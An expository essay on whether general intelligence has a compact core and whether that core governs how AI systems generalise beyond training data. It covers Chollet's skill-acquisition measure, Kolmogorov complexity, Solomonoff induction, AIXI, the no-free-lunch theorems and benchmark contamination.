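# Does intelligence have a compact core, and does that core determine how AI generalises beyond its training data?

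## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including ones new to the learner. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence disagree about what produces it. Some attribute it to a core, meaning one small mechanism that learns and solves problems in every domain and works because the world has regular structure. Others regard it as a large collection of specialised abilities, and still others think it comes from learning on very broad data. The answer matters for predicting how an AI system will perform on problems unlike those in its training.

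*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57, a game-playing program from DeepMind, needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. The paper presents a later agent that needed 390 million. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) equates 200 million frames with 38.5 days of real-time play, so Agent57 needed about 41 years of play and the later agent about 75 days.

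People can need far less. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that one of its authors scored about 3,500 points in an Atari game after five minutes of play and 7,810 after fifteen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of machine intelligence, later had 486 members of the public play newly invented games without instructions or a stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Not everyone succeeded, and a game qualified for the test if at least two of its ten players finished it.

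The contrast has more than one possible explanation. A person may learn fast because of a powerful general mechanism, or because of decades spent among objects, obstacles and other creatures. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* mentions that novices may wrongly take the fish in the Atari game to be harmful. They seem to be applying earlier experience to a new game.

### Two claims that often travel together

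The *existence claim* is that general intelligence has a compact core. The *generalisation claim* is that this core, rather than the breadth of the training data, determines out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. OOD generalisation is performance on inputs or tasks that differ systematically from the training data.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares connects the idea of a compact core to generalisation. He says that many kinds of training teach an AI system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that "a simple logical structure" underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about bags of apples. He therefore expects some future system to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats. This is a forecast, and Soares says he is summarising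 his position more than arguing for it.

Either claim could hold without the other. Suppose one small procedure does all the reasoning in a system, but can work only with concepts supplied by the training data. The existence claim is then true but the generalisation claim is false, because the system would need broader data to extend its reach. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give a somewhat similar description of the reasoning systems of 2025, which they say are reliable in domains where the training data provide coverage and the system can check its answers, but limited elsewhere.

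The opposite case needs more care, because the generalisation claim refers to a core and so assumes that one exists. Even without a compact core, the learner's own machinery could matter more than its data. An animal born with dozens of separate mechanisms for faces, places, quantities and the intentions of others might cope with strange surroundings after very little experience. It would owe this to its machinery, but that machinery need not be compact. So a result showing that broader data improve OOD performance counts against the generalisation claim but has little bearing on the existence claim.

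### Four meanings of "compact"

A learner can be compact in the sense that a *short program* specifies it. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. Changing the computer shifts K by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so in practice people compare the lengths of programs they have found.

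*ARC-AGI-3* used such a comparison to check that its games were different from one another. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, which means it was no longer than their average length.

"Compact" can also mean *a single process rather than an assembly of parts*, which is different from having a short program. For example, a few lines of code can generate every possible program in turn and keep the first one that fits the problem. This search would be hopelessly slow, and it might find an entirely different solver for every problem. It is one process if we count the search, but an endless assembly if we count the solvers.

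In psychology, a compact core can also mean *one statistical dimension across tests*. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests correlated, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. As Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, an ability in this sense is a construct that researchers infer from scores, not something they measure directly in an individual mind. A general factor summarises *differences* between test-takers. If every human had exactly the same core, it would contribute nothing to those differences, and no factor would reveal it. A general factor could also appear without a common core, if many separate mechanisms varied together because they were affected by the same blood supply or school system.

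Lastly, there is *a small trained network*. A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and some capable networks have few of them. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a collection in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Each trained network holds an answer to only one puzzle, so any generality the system has lies in the training procedure.

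Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, come apart in the other direction. A bare version of the code that defines and trains one takes a few hundred lines, while the resulting network can have hundreds of billions of weights. There is no paradox here, because the code works on data:

K(trained network) ≤ K(training code) + K(training data) + K(random choices) + constant

Even with a short code, trillions of words of text make the right-hand side enormous, so the inequality allows a very intricate network but does not require one. Training might produce a network simpler than the data. Evidence that the learning program is short therefore does not establish that the trained system has a small core.

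### What the data supply and what the learner brings

The *training distribution* describes where a system's training examples come from and how likely each kind of example is. For a pet photo classifier, it might be pictures that owners post online, 60% dogs and 40% cats, mostly in daylight. Classifiers are traditionally tested on a random share of the same pictures, held back from training. These examples are new to the classifier but come from the same distribution, so a good score doesn't show how well it will handle X-rays of cats.

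Any finite set of examples can be continued in more than one way. After 2, 4, 8 the next number may be 16, if each term doubles the last, or 14, if the gaps grow by two each time. *Inductive bias*, or a prior, is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over the other before it sees more data. It can come from the shape of a network, the training method, human design or evolution. The generalisation claim is largely that the right inductive bias matters more than additional examples.

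Trained networks can themselves learn. In *in-context learning*, a language model learns a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given "sea becomes aes, dog becomes god, lamp becomes", a capable model infers that the task is to reverse the letters and continues with "pmal". The training program and the trained network are therefore both learners, and a core could be in either. A short training program might produce a vast network that contains a small, general learning mechanism.

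### Ways of departing from the training data

"Out of distribution" covers several situations that place quite different demands on a learner. For example, a learner might be trained only to add numbers of up to three digits.

| Departure | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The appearance of the problem | 417 + 385 in unfamiliar handwriting |
| New combinations of known parts | The arrangement of familiar elements | "Double the sum of 417 and 385", after separate training on adding and on doubling |
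| Longer problems | The number of steps | Two twenty-digit numbers |
| Changed rules | The right answer to the same question | Base eight, where 12 + 7 makes 21 |
| New tasks | The kind of question | Finding the next number in a sequence |

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, offers a formal way to sort such cases. If x is an input and y the correct output, then p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The term p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes the task, or which output belongs to which input. A change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same is called covariate shift. New handwriting, new combinations and longer sums are all examples of covariate shift.

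Generalising to longer sums is harder than generalising to new handwriting. A learner with many stored examples may cope with new handwriting because it resembles some of them. Twenty-digit sums do not closely resemble three-digit ones, so if a learner trained on three-digit sums succeeds on them, that suggests it has learned the carrying procedure. Hupkes and colleagues list studies in which neural networks scored very well on random test splits but failed on new combinations or longer sequences.

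When the rules change, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but a compliment about mascara. If the input doesn't show which product is under review, no learner can be right in both cases, and it is unclear what good generalisation would mean. A fair test has to state or demonstrate the new rule, and it then measures how well the system adapts. The position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* takes this approach with algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages, where familiar procedures need unfamiliar notation. The language models tested transferred their skill only to a limited extent, which the paper attributes to the entanglement of reasoning with knowledge in such models. The experiments establish the poor transfer for models that newer ones have since replaced, but the proposed cause is a hypothesis.

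A new task can change both the inputs and the correct outputs, which Hupkes and colleagues call full shift. It can also change only the correct outputs. For example, the same sentence can have one label when the task is to judge sentiment and another when it is to judge toxicity.

### How far generalisation reaches, and new to whom

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, grades generalisation by how wide a range of situations it covers. The lowest grade is the *absence* of generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position and so faces no uncertainty. *Local* generalisation handles new examples from a known distribution that has been densely sampled, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations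 that the system's makers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier experience. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of extreme generalisation except biological intelligence, and he doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had reached broad generalisation.

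The grades are qualitative, and some cases don't fit them well. For example, twenty-digit addition lies outside the range the training examples cover, even though it is a single well-defined task and so seems to fit the local grade.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who finds the situation new. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, while *developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. For example, a 1960s program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its programmer knew that kind of puzzle and could work out the general form of the solution beforehand, so a puzzle could be new to the program but not to the programmer.

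The distinction matters because developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and counts both against the system. He also applies the stricter standard to people, with evolutionary history in the developer's place, and says modern humans meet it because they handle situations their ancestors never faced. The official leaderboard of *ARC-AGI-3* follows the same principle and is meant to include only systems that nobody has specially prepared for its games.

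### Why "out of distribution" is hard to establish

To call a test out of distribution, researchers need to know the training distribution, but outsiders usually don't know it for the largest models. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) observed that developers rarely disclosed their training data, that these datasets contained trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that they almost certainly included test questions from widely used benchmarks. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies in which the experimenters assume that the test and training data differ but cannot or do not check.

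Disclosure would help but would not solve the problem. Before training on a particular task, modern systems go through pretraining, a long first stage of training on very broad data. Even if a researcher carefully separates the task's training and test sets, the pretraining data may still resemble the test data. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), a drop in score then reflects how much the test data differs from all the earlier data combined, and an apparent gain in generalisation may come from better use of what pretraining already supplied.

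*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the prompt format, the scoring rule and the judges in a benchmark's distribution, along with its content. A model can look robust because a benchmark is close to its pretraining data, but still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

The designers of the ARC puzzles kept the test puzzles private to prevent memorisation. When Chollet and colleagues checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt presented the grids as arrays of integers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's written reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. They concluded that ARC material was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score. The private puzzles may have stayed secret. If the public puzzles are similar enough to them,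 a developer can have a model generate and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, until the training data contains many that are close to the private ones.

One remedy is to train a model from scratch on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and tests it on versions with typing errors in a controlled share of the words. The model reads single characters, so an error cannot also change how the text is divided into units. The test text really does differ from the training data, and the size of the difference can be adjusted, but this is a toy model, and its behaviour may not carry over to systems trained on far broader data.

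The other remedy is to keep large models and invent new tests. The private games of *ARC-AGI-3* are designed to differ from one another and from the public games, and so from everything the Foundation has published. Outsiders still cannot measure how much they differ from whatever a laboratory has generated for its own training.

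## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. If so, a high score shows how well the system performs that task, but not how efficiently it learns.

In the 1970s many researchers thought chess required the full range of rational thought, so a machine that mastered it would need that range too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor its methods carried over to anything except similar board games. Skill at chess is reasonable evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing the game and anyone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also serve other purposes. A machine can reach the same standard without having those general abilities.

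One shortcut is prior knowledge, as in the puzzle-solving program ANALOGY, whose programmer had done the thinking in advance. Another is training data. A program could store a good move for every situation it has met in a video game, then respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. How well it handles unfamiliar situations depends on its rule for judging similarity, which more data does not change. But with enough data, every new situation is close to a stored one, so the program could master any game for which examples are unlimited.

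Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled this lookup program. He pointed to OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it. This shows that OpenAI Five was brittle, but it doesn't show that every trained network works like a lookup table. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalise better, but said high skill alone could not prove that they did.

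### The formal definition

The definition begins with a *task*, which presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move. The learner produces a *skill program*, which gives the responses. With a neural network, the learner is the training algorithm together with the untrained network, and the skill program is the trained network with its weights frozen.

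At each training step, the learner writes a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the learner updates itself from the feedback. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the *curriculum*. After training, the learner writes a final skill program, which is evaluated on further situations without the learner's involvement. The program's skill is the total score it would achieve, on average, in this evaluation.

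The other quantities compare programs by length. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K, and a conditional version of it. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is available as input. If y contains nothing useful about x, then K(x | y) is about the same as K(x). If y contains all of x, it is close to zero. Three objects appear in the formulas:

- S is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation.
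- R is the shortest program that would have performed as well as possible in training.
- L₀ is the learner before training.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of S that is still missing when both R and L₀ are available:

GD = K(S | R, L₀) / K(S)

Chollet describes GD in words as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained. He also gives a simpler version that omits L₀ and so ignores what developers have built into the learner.

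Suppose a learner has to label points on a line as true or false. In training it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero". This rule fails if the evaluation includes −0.1 and the right label is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program, and that a system that finds only the simplest rule for past data can succeed only where GD is zero.

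The shortest program that gets a long list of three-digit sums right is probably the ordinary carrying procedure, which also works for twenty digits. Under the formula, the GD of extending from three-digit to twenty-digit sums would then be close to zero, even though neural networks have often failed on problems longer than those they were trained on.

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner already contains at the start:

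P = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S)

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training:

E = (1 / K(S)) × Σₜ [K(S | Lₜ) − K(S | Lₜ, dataₜ)]

Here Lₜ is the learner at step t. Each term measures how much a perfect learner could have found out about the solution from the data at that step. Noise adds nothing, and neither does repeating something the learner has already absorbed. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten of a hundred steps, the other ninety don't count as experience for it, though they do for a slow learner that needs all hundred.

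Finally, intelligence is an average over a *scope*, meaning a chosen set of tasks:

I = average over tasks T of [ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The fraction GD / (P + E) divides the difficulty of the task by the information the learner had about it. The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the learner to the required skill θ(T), weighting each by its probability p(C). Curricula that fail contribute nothing, so an unreliable learner scores lower. ω(T) is the value people place on achieving the required skill. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the learner can reach instead of a fixed requirement.

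### A worked example

Suppose two learners attempt a task, both reach the required skill after every curriculum, and ω(T) × θ(T) equals 1. The numbers are invented.

| | Fast learner | Well-prepared learner |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 | 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 |

An ordinary test of skill would give the two learners equal scores, but on this measure the fast learner is three times as intelligent. If the fast learner reached the required skill after only half of the curricula, weighted by probability, its score would fall to 1.0, which is still higher than the other learner's.

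GD covers only what the learner lacks at the start, so it can't exceed 1 − P. For example, a learner with priors of 0.5 could not face a difficulty of 0.6.

If a learner can print S, the shortest solution, after training, then apart from lucky guesses, all the information in S must have come from the learner's initial state or its data, so P + E is at least about 1. The fast learner's total is only 0.3, so it must have solved the task with a different program, one that contains little information about S.

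### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of K. He also shows that the ratios depend on the programming language. If GD is 1/100 in one language, then in another where every program needs a million more bits, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100. That is almost 1, so the same task goes from very easy to nearly as hard as possible. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) objects that the formula would need an oracle to give an unbiased difficulty for every problem.

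One reply is to fix a language with as little built-in information as possible, which Gurevich accepts in principle. He thinks the mathematics can still serve as inspiration, and that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on it. Chollet's practical advice doesn't require calculating K. He recommends comparing two systems on tasks that both can learn, setting a level of skill that both can reach, making their prior knowledge as similar as possible, and seeing which needs less experience. This supports a ranking under stated conditions, but not a figure such as 2.0. His ARC puzzles, which a later section covers, are an attempt to create such conditions.

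People also choose the scope and the weights, and their choices can change which learner ranks first. Suppose one learner scores 2.0 on grid puzzles and 0.2 on finding its way around buildings, while another scores 0.7 and 1.0. With equal weights of 1, the first learner averages 1.1 and the second 0.85. If the weight on navigation is raised to 3, the averages become 1.3 and 1.85.

The choice of scope also affects how intelligent people appear. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when the aim is the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He accepts that the value of a scope is subjective but argues that any measure of intelligence needs a scope. He chooses human-relevant tasks because they are the only ones we can assess meaningfully, and rejects Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's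 attempt to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale.

The basic formula doesn't account for how much computation a learner uses, so a learner that needs a second gets the same score as one that needs a thousand years, if everything else is equal. Kolmogorov complexity makes this problem worse because it measures a program's length but not its running time. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could use them to play perfectly by searching every possible game to the end, though the search would take impractically long. By this measure, a beginner who has just read the rules already has most of the solution, much like a grandmaster.

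Chollet left out computing, time, energy and risk because he thought information efficiency was the most useful focus for research at the time. He suggested that others add them. *ARC-AGI-3* later combined data, time, computing and risk in a single measure, the number of actions a system needs to solve a new environment. Actions are easy to count and allow a direct comparison with people. The count discourages blind trial and error, but it doesn't include the computing a system does between actions.

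Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that learning efficiency doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Studies show that children learn better than adults, so by that measure human intelligence would decline with age. AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, which would make them far more intelligent than people. Learning curves can also cross, since one student may learn quickly at first and then slow down, while another starts slowly but is faster near the end.

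Chollet's formula accounts for two of these points. Memorising scores almost nothing because it involves no generalisation. The formula also fixes the required skill level, so when two students' curves cross, the better student is the one who reaches that level with less information. The ranking may change with the level, just as the ranking of runners may change with the distance. Chen also thinks the definition assumes unlimited data, but in the formula additional experience lowers the score. The point about children is stronger. An adult's knowledge counts as priors, so an adult could score below a child, although most people regard knowledge and judgement as part of intelligence.

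Gurevich consulted the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Gurevich doubts that everything people call intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, but he finds it hard to deny that this is one sign of it. Chollet presents his definition only as a useful target for research and says other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

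### Definitions based on performance

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) consider only what a system can do, not how it came to do it. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar target from expert surveys, a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

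Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels instead of a single threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the levels combine how well a system performs with how wide a range of tasks it covers, and that the highest level requires it to outperform every human. The levels measure performance rather than the process behind it. Under the proposal, a general system should also be able to learn new skills, which overlaps with Chollet's approach. One definition in the forecasting report also requires flexible adaptation to new situations.

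Performance definitions are useful in practice, because an employer who wants to know whether a system can do the accounts has little reason to care how much data it trained on. But "outperform humans" is vague. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the comparison could be with the best human at each task, a randomly selected one or the average. It also connects the competing definitions to commercial interests. For instance, an agreement linked to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI excluded Microsoft from the benefits of AGI, so the definition of AGI affected how the two companies divided their rights.

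Several papers in 2026 compared the definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups the definitions by what they count as an achievement. The table gives its main points for and against each group.

| What the definition counts | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Beating people at a set of cognitive tasks | Expert-level work across many fields is a plain practical fact | Whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks |
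| Doing most paid work, more cheaply than people | It measures a consequence that matters to society | A system can displace workers through cost or scale, without matching human thought |
| Level of performance and breadth | It treats breadth as a separate requirement | The tests it needs are unfinished |
| Matching an educated adult across the main human mental abilities | It draws on a century of test design, and strength in a few areas isn't enough | Tests designed for people may measure something else in machines |
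| Efficiency in learning new tasks | It can expose failures that familiar tasks hide | Its benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle |

Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. The first definition could support the claim if people accept that the chosen tasks are broad enough. The second cannot settle it without evidence that systems are replacing labour across the economy, and the other three do not support it. More evidence about what systems can do would not resolve such disagreements, because each side defines AGI differently. He assessed systems from 2024 and 2025 and did all the scoring himself.

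In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, favour definitions of intelligence based on learning. They argue that definitions based on performance require an endless and growing list of tests, while those based on learning come with a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. They say Chollet contradicts himself by describing human intelligence as general in a limited sense. They propose a system that can adapt to exceed people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do.

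This avoids using human ability as the upper limit, but it brings back two earlier problems. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "useful", so someone still has to choose the tasks. Speed also doesn't distinguish an efficient learner from one that already had most of the answer, a difference that the priors term in Chollet's formula is meant to capture.

This distinction is especially hard to draw for large language models. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a system with broad enough pretraining can satisfy a definition based on learning merely by simulating learning. Such definitions often don't specify whether picking up a task from a prompt counts as learning. In principle, Chollet's formula resolves this by treating what the model knew about the task before the prompt as priors and the relevant information the prompt adds as experience. In practice, nobody can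 measure either quantity for a large model.

*Physical AI* (2026) observes that a large but fixed set of abilities is weak evidence that a system can adapt, and that learning quickly within a narrow family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth. It adds that existing skills may be enough to handle an unfamiliar situation. Success on a new problem therefore doesn't necessarily show that a system has learned something new.

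### What the formula leaves open about a core

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* identifies another family of definitions, which appeal to a unifying mechanism, and calls them aspirations. Requiring general intelligence to come from a single mechanism would partly settle by definition whether a compact core exists. Chollet's formula avoids this because it measures what a learner achieves with the information it has, whatever mechanism it uses.

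The formula also doesn't require the learner to be small. Its priors term measures how much information the learner's initial state contains about a particular solution, and Chollet notes that a large store of irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to it. A compact learning procedure and a huge collection of separate mechanisms could receive the same score. Chollet does think that general intelligence needs only a small codebase, but the formula doesn't depend on this belief.

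Chollet also rejects both traditional views of the human mind, as a collection of special-purpose programs and as a blank slate. He thinks people learn efficiently because they are born with assumptions about the world and about how to learn. He says tests should control for innate knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, but not for innate learning strategies, because those strategies are intelligence itself. Under the formula, however, anything in L₀ that shortens the route to S counts as priors, whether it is a fact or a way of learning, and Chollet concedes that the boundary between the two is subjective.

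The definition cannot settle the generalisation claim either, because that claim is factual. A system trained on an enormous range of data could perform extremely well on problems unlike anything in that data and still score low under the definition, because it used so much information.

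## What theory allows: universal learners and their limits

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that can, in principle, learn any pattern a computer program can generate. If a short program could carry out this method, the existence claim would be true in at least one sense of "compact". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, observes that researchers now often bring up the method when trying to explain why neural networks generalise.

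### Solomonoff induction

The task is to predict the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Solomonoff's method starts with every program that can run on a fixed general-purpose computer, known as the *reference machine*. A program p that is |p| bits long has the weight 2^(−|p|), which is the probability that |p| coin tosses would spell it out. As each bit arrives, the method discards the programs whose output disagrees with it. The prediction is a weighted average over the programs that remain. If x stands for the bits so far and x1 for the same bits followed by a 1, then:

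M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x1) / M(x)

Suppose the bits so far are 010101 and only two programs remain. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 9 bits long and prints 010101 and then only ones. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. The lengths are invented, and a real calculation would include infinitely many programs.

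The method works because its prediction contains every hypothesis. If a hypothesis has weight w, the probability that the whole mixture gives to any sequence is at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it, since the other hypotheses can only add to the total. Now let each prediction cost −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that a probability of 50% costs one bit and 25% costs two. It follows that:

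total cost of the mixture ≤ total cost of the hypothesis + log₂(1/w)

If w is 1/1024, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the hypothesis's, even over a million predictions. A bound of this kind holds for every hypothesis at once, so nobody has to know in advance which one is best. When a deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Leike and Hutter (2015) cite this result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

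Sterkenburg doubts the common view that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. The guarantee requires every hypothesis to have some weight. With infinitely many hypotheses, some must have less weight than others, but the proof doesn't require short programs to have the most. The weights do affect how quickly the mixture learns, as the term log₂(1/w) shows.

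No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and there is no general method for telling which. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a deeper obstacle in 1963. Every predictor that can run on a computer fails on some pattern that a computer can generate. A program can generate such a pattern by running the predictor and, at each step, printing whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities, but its user never knows how close the current approximation is, and the next one may be worse.

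### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Prediction is only part of intelligence, since an intelligent system also has to act. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. An agent π has the score:

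Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which by definition never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Full reward in one environment of complexity 3 (weight 1/8) therefore adds as much to the score as full reward in 128 environments of complexity 10 (weight 1/1024 each). Unlike Chollet's measure, the formula doesn't penalise prior knowledge.

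Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. The learner takes the best known action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Chess has a small weight in their measure of intelligence, so Deep Blue's skill adds little to its score. The basic learner scores higher because it gains something in almost every environment with any regularity. It still misses some very simple patterns. For example, it can't learn to alternate between "up" and "down" because it doesn't use its previous action to choose the next one, though a version with a longer memory can.

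AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, so it has the highest possible Υ by definition. Its definition fits on one line, but like Solomonoff induction it is not computable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Υ is uncomputable for the same reason, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that it is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

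AIXI has a compact definition, but no program of any length implements it. It therefore can't be an example of a short program that is generally intelligent, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that general intelligence is simple.

### No free lunch

Solomonoff induction and AIXI both favour some possibilities over others from the start. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible way of labelling the inputs instead counts equally, all learners have the same average accuracy on inputs they have not seen.

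Suppose three switches control a lamp. There are eight settings, from 000 to 111, and for each one the lamp is either off (0) or on (1). Two learners see that the lamp is off at 000, 001 and 010 and on at 100 and 101. They have to predict its state at 011, 110 and 111, for which there are 2³ = 8 possibilities. One learner concludes that the lamp follows the first switch and predicts 0, 1, 1. The other predicts that the lamp will be off at all three.

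| Actual state at 011, 110, 111 | Correct: "follows the first switch" | Correct: "always off" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both learners average 50%, and so would any other. The same holds for each of the 32 possible outcomes of the first five observations, so the average over all 256 labellings is also 50%. More data wouldn't help predict the settings that remain unseen.

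If giving every problem equal weight were the right way to average performance, general intelligence would be impossible. Hernández-Orallo (2019) makes this point in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* and describes the alternative of treating problems as programs and giving shorter programs more weight. Some agents can then perform better than others in general.

### The reply that the world is structured

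Almost all labellings have no pattern. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings can be compressed by more than 10 bits. For a large set of inputs, the no-free-lunch average is therefore mostly an average over effectively random labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that problems with such labels are extremely rare in practice. Real problems share much structure, and a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn those that are simple. They also argue that neural networks have a suitable preference, a claim that a later section examines.

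This reply accepts the theorem but rejects its equal weighting of all labellings. One learner can suit data with short descriptions better than another, but whether real data have short descriptions is an empirical question. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours simplicity by some measure. Saying that a learner prefers simplicity is therefore informative only if we specify the measure and show that it suits the data.

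The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators describe the relevant structure differently, as compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, and the number of these smaller functions grows no faster than some power of d. For example, whether a 1,000-bit string has an odd number of ones depends on every bit. A complete table of answers would need 2^1000 entries, but 999 two-input steps are enough, each combining the running result with the next bit.

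Poggio and the mathematician Maia Fraser stated in 2024 that every efficiently computable function has this form, and *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) gives a proof. The proof converts an efficient computation into a circuit with a moderate number of logic gates, each with only a few inputs. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (2026), Poggio and Gabrieli conclude that this structure makes learning possible, and that without it no finite learner could generalise beyond its training data.

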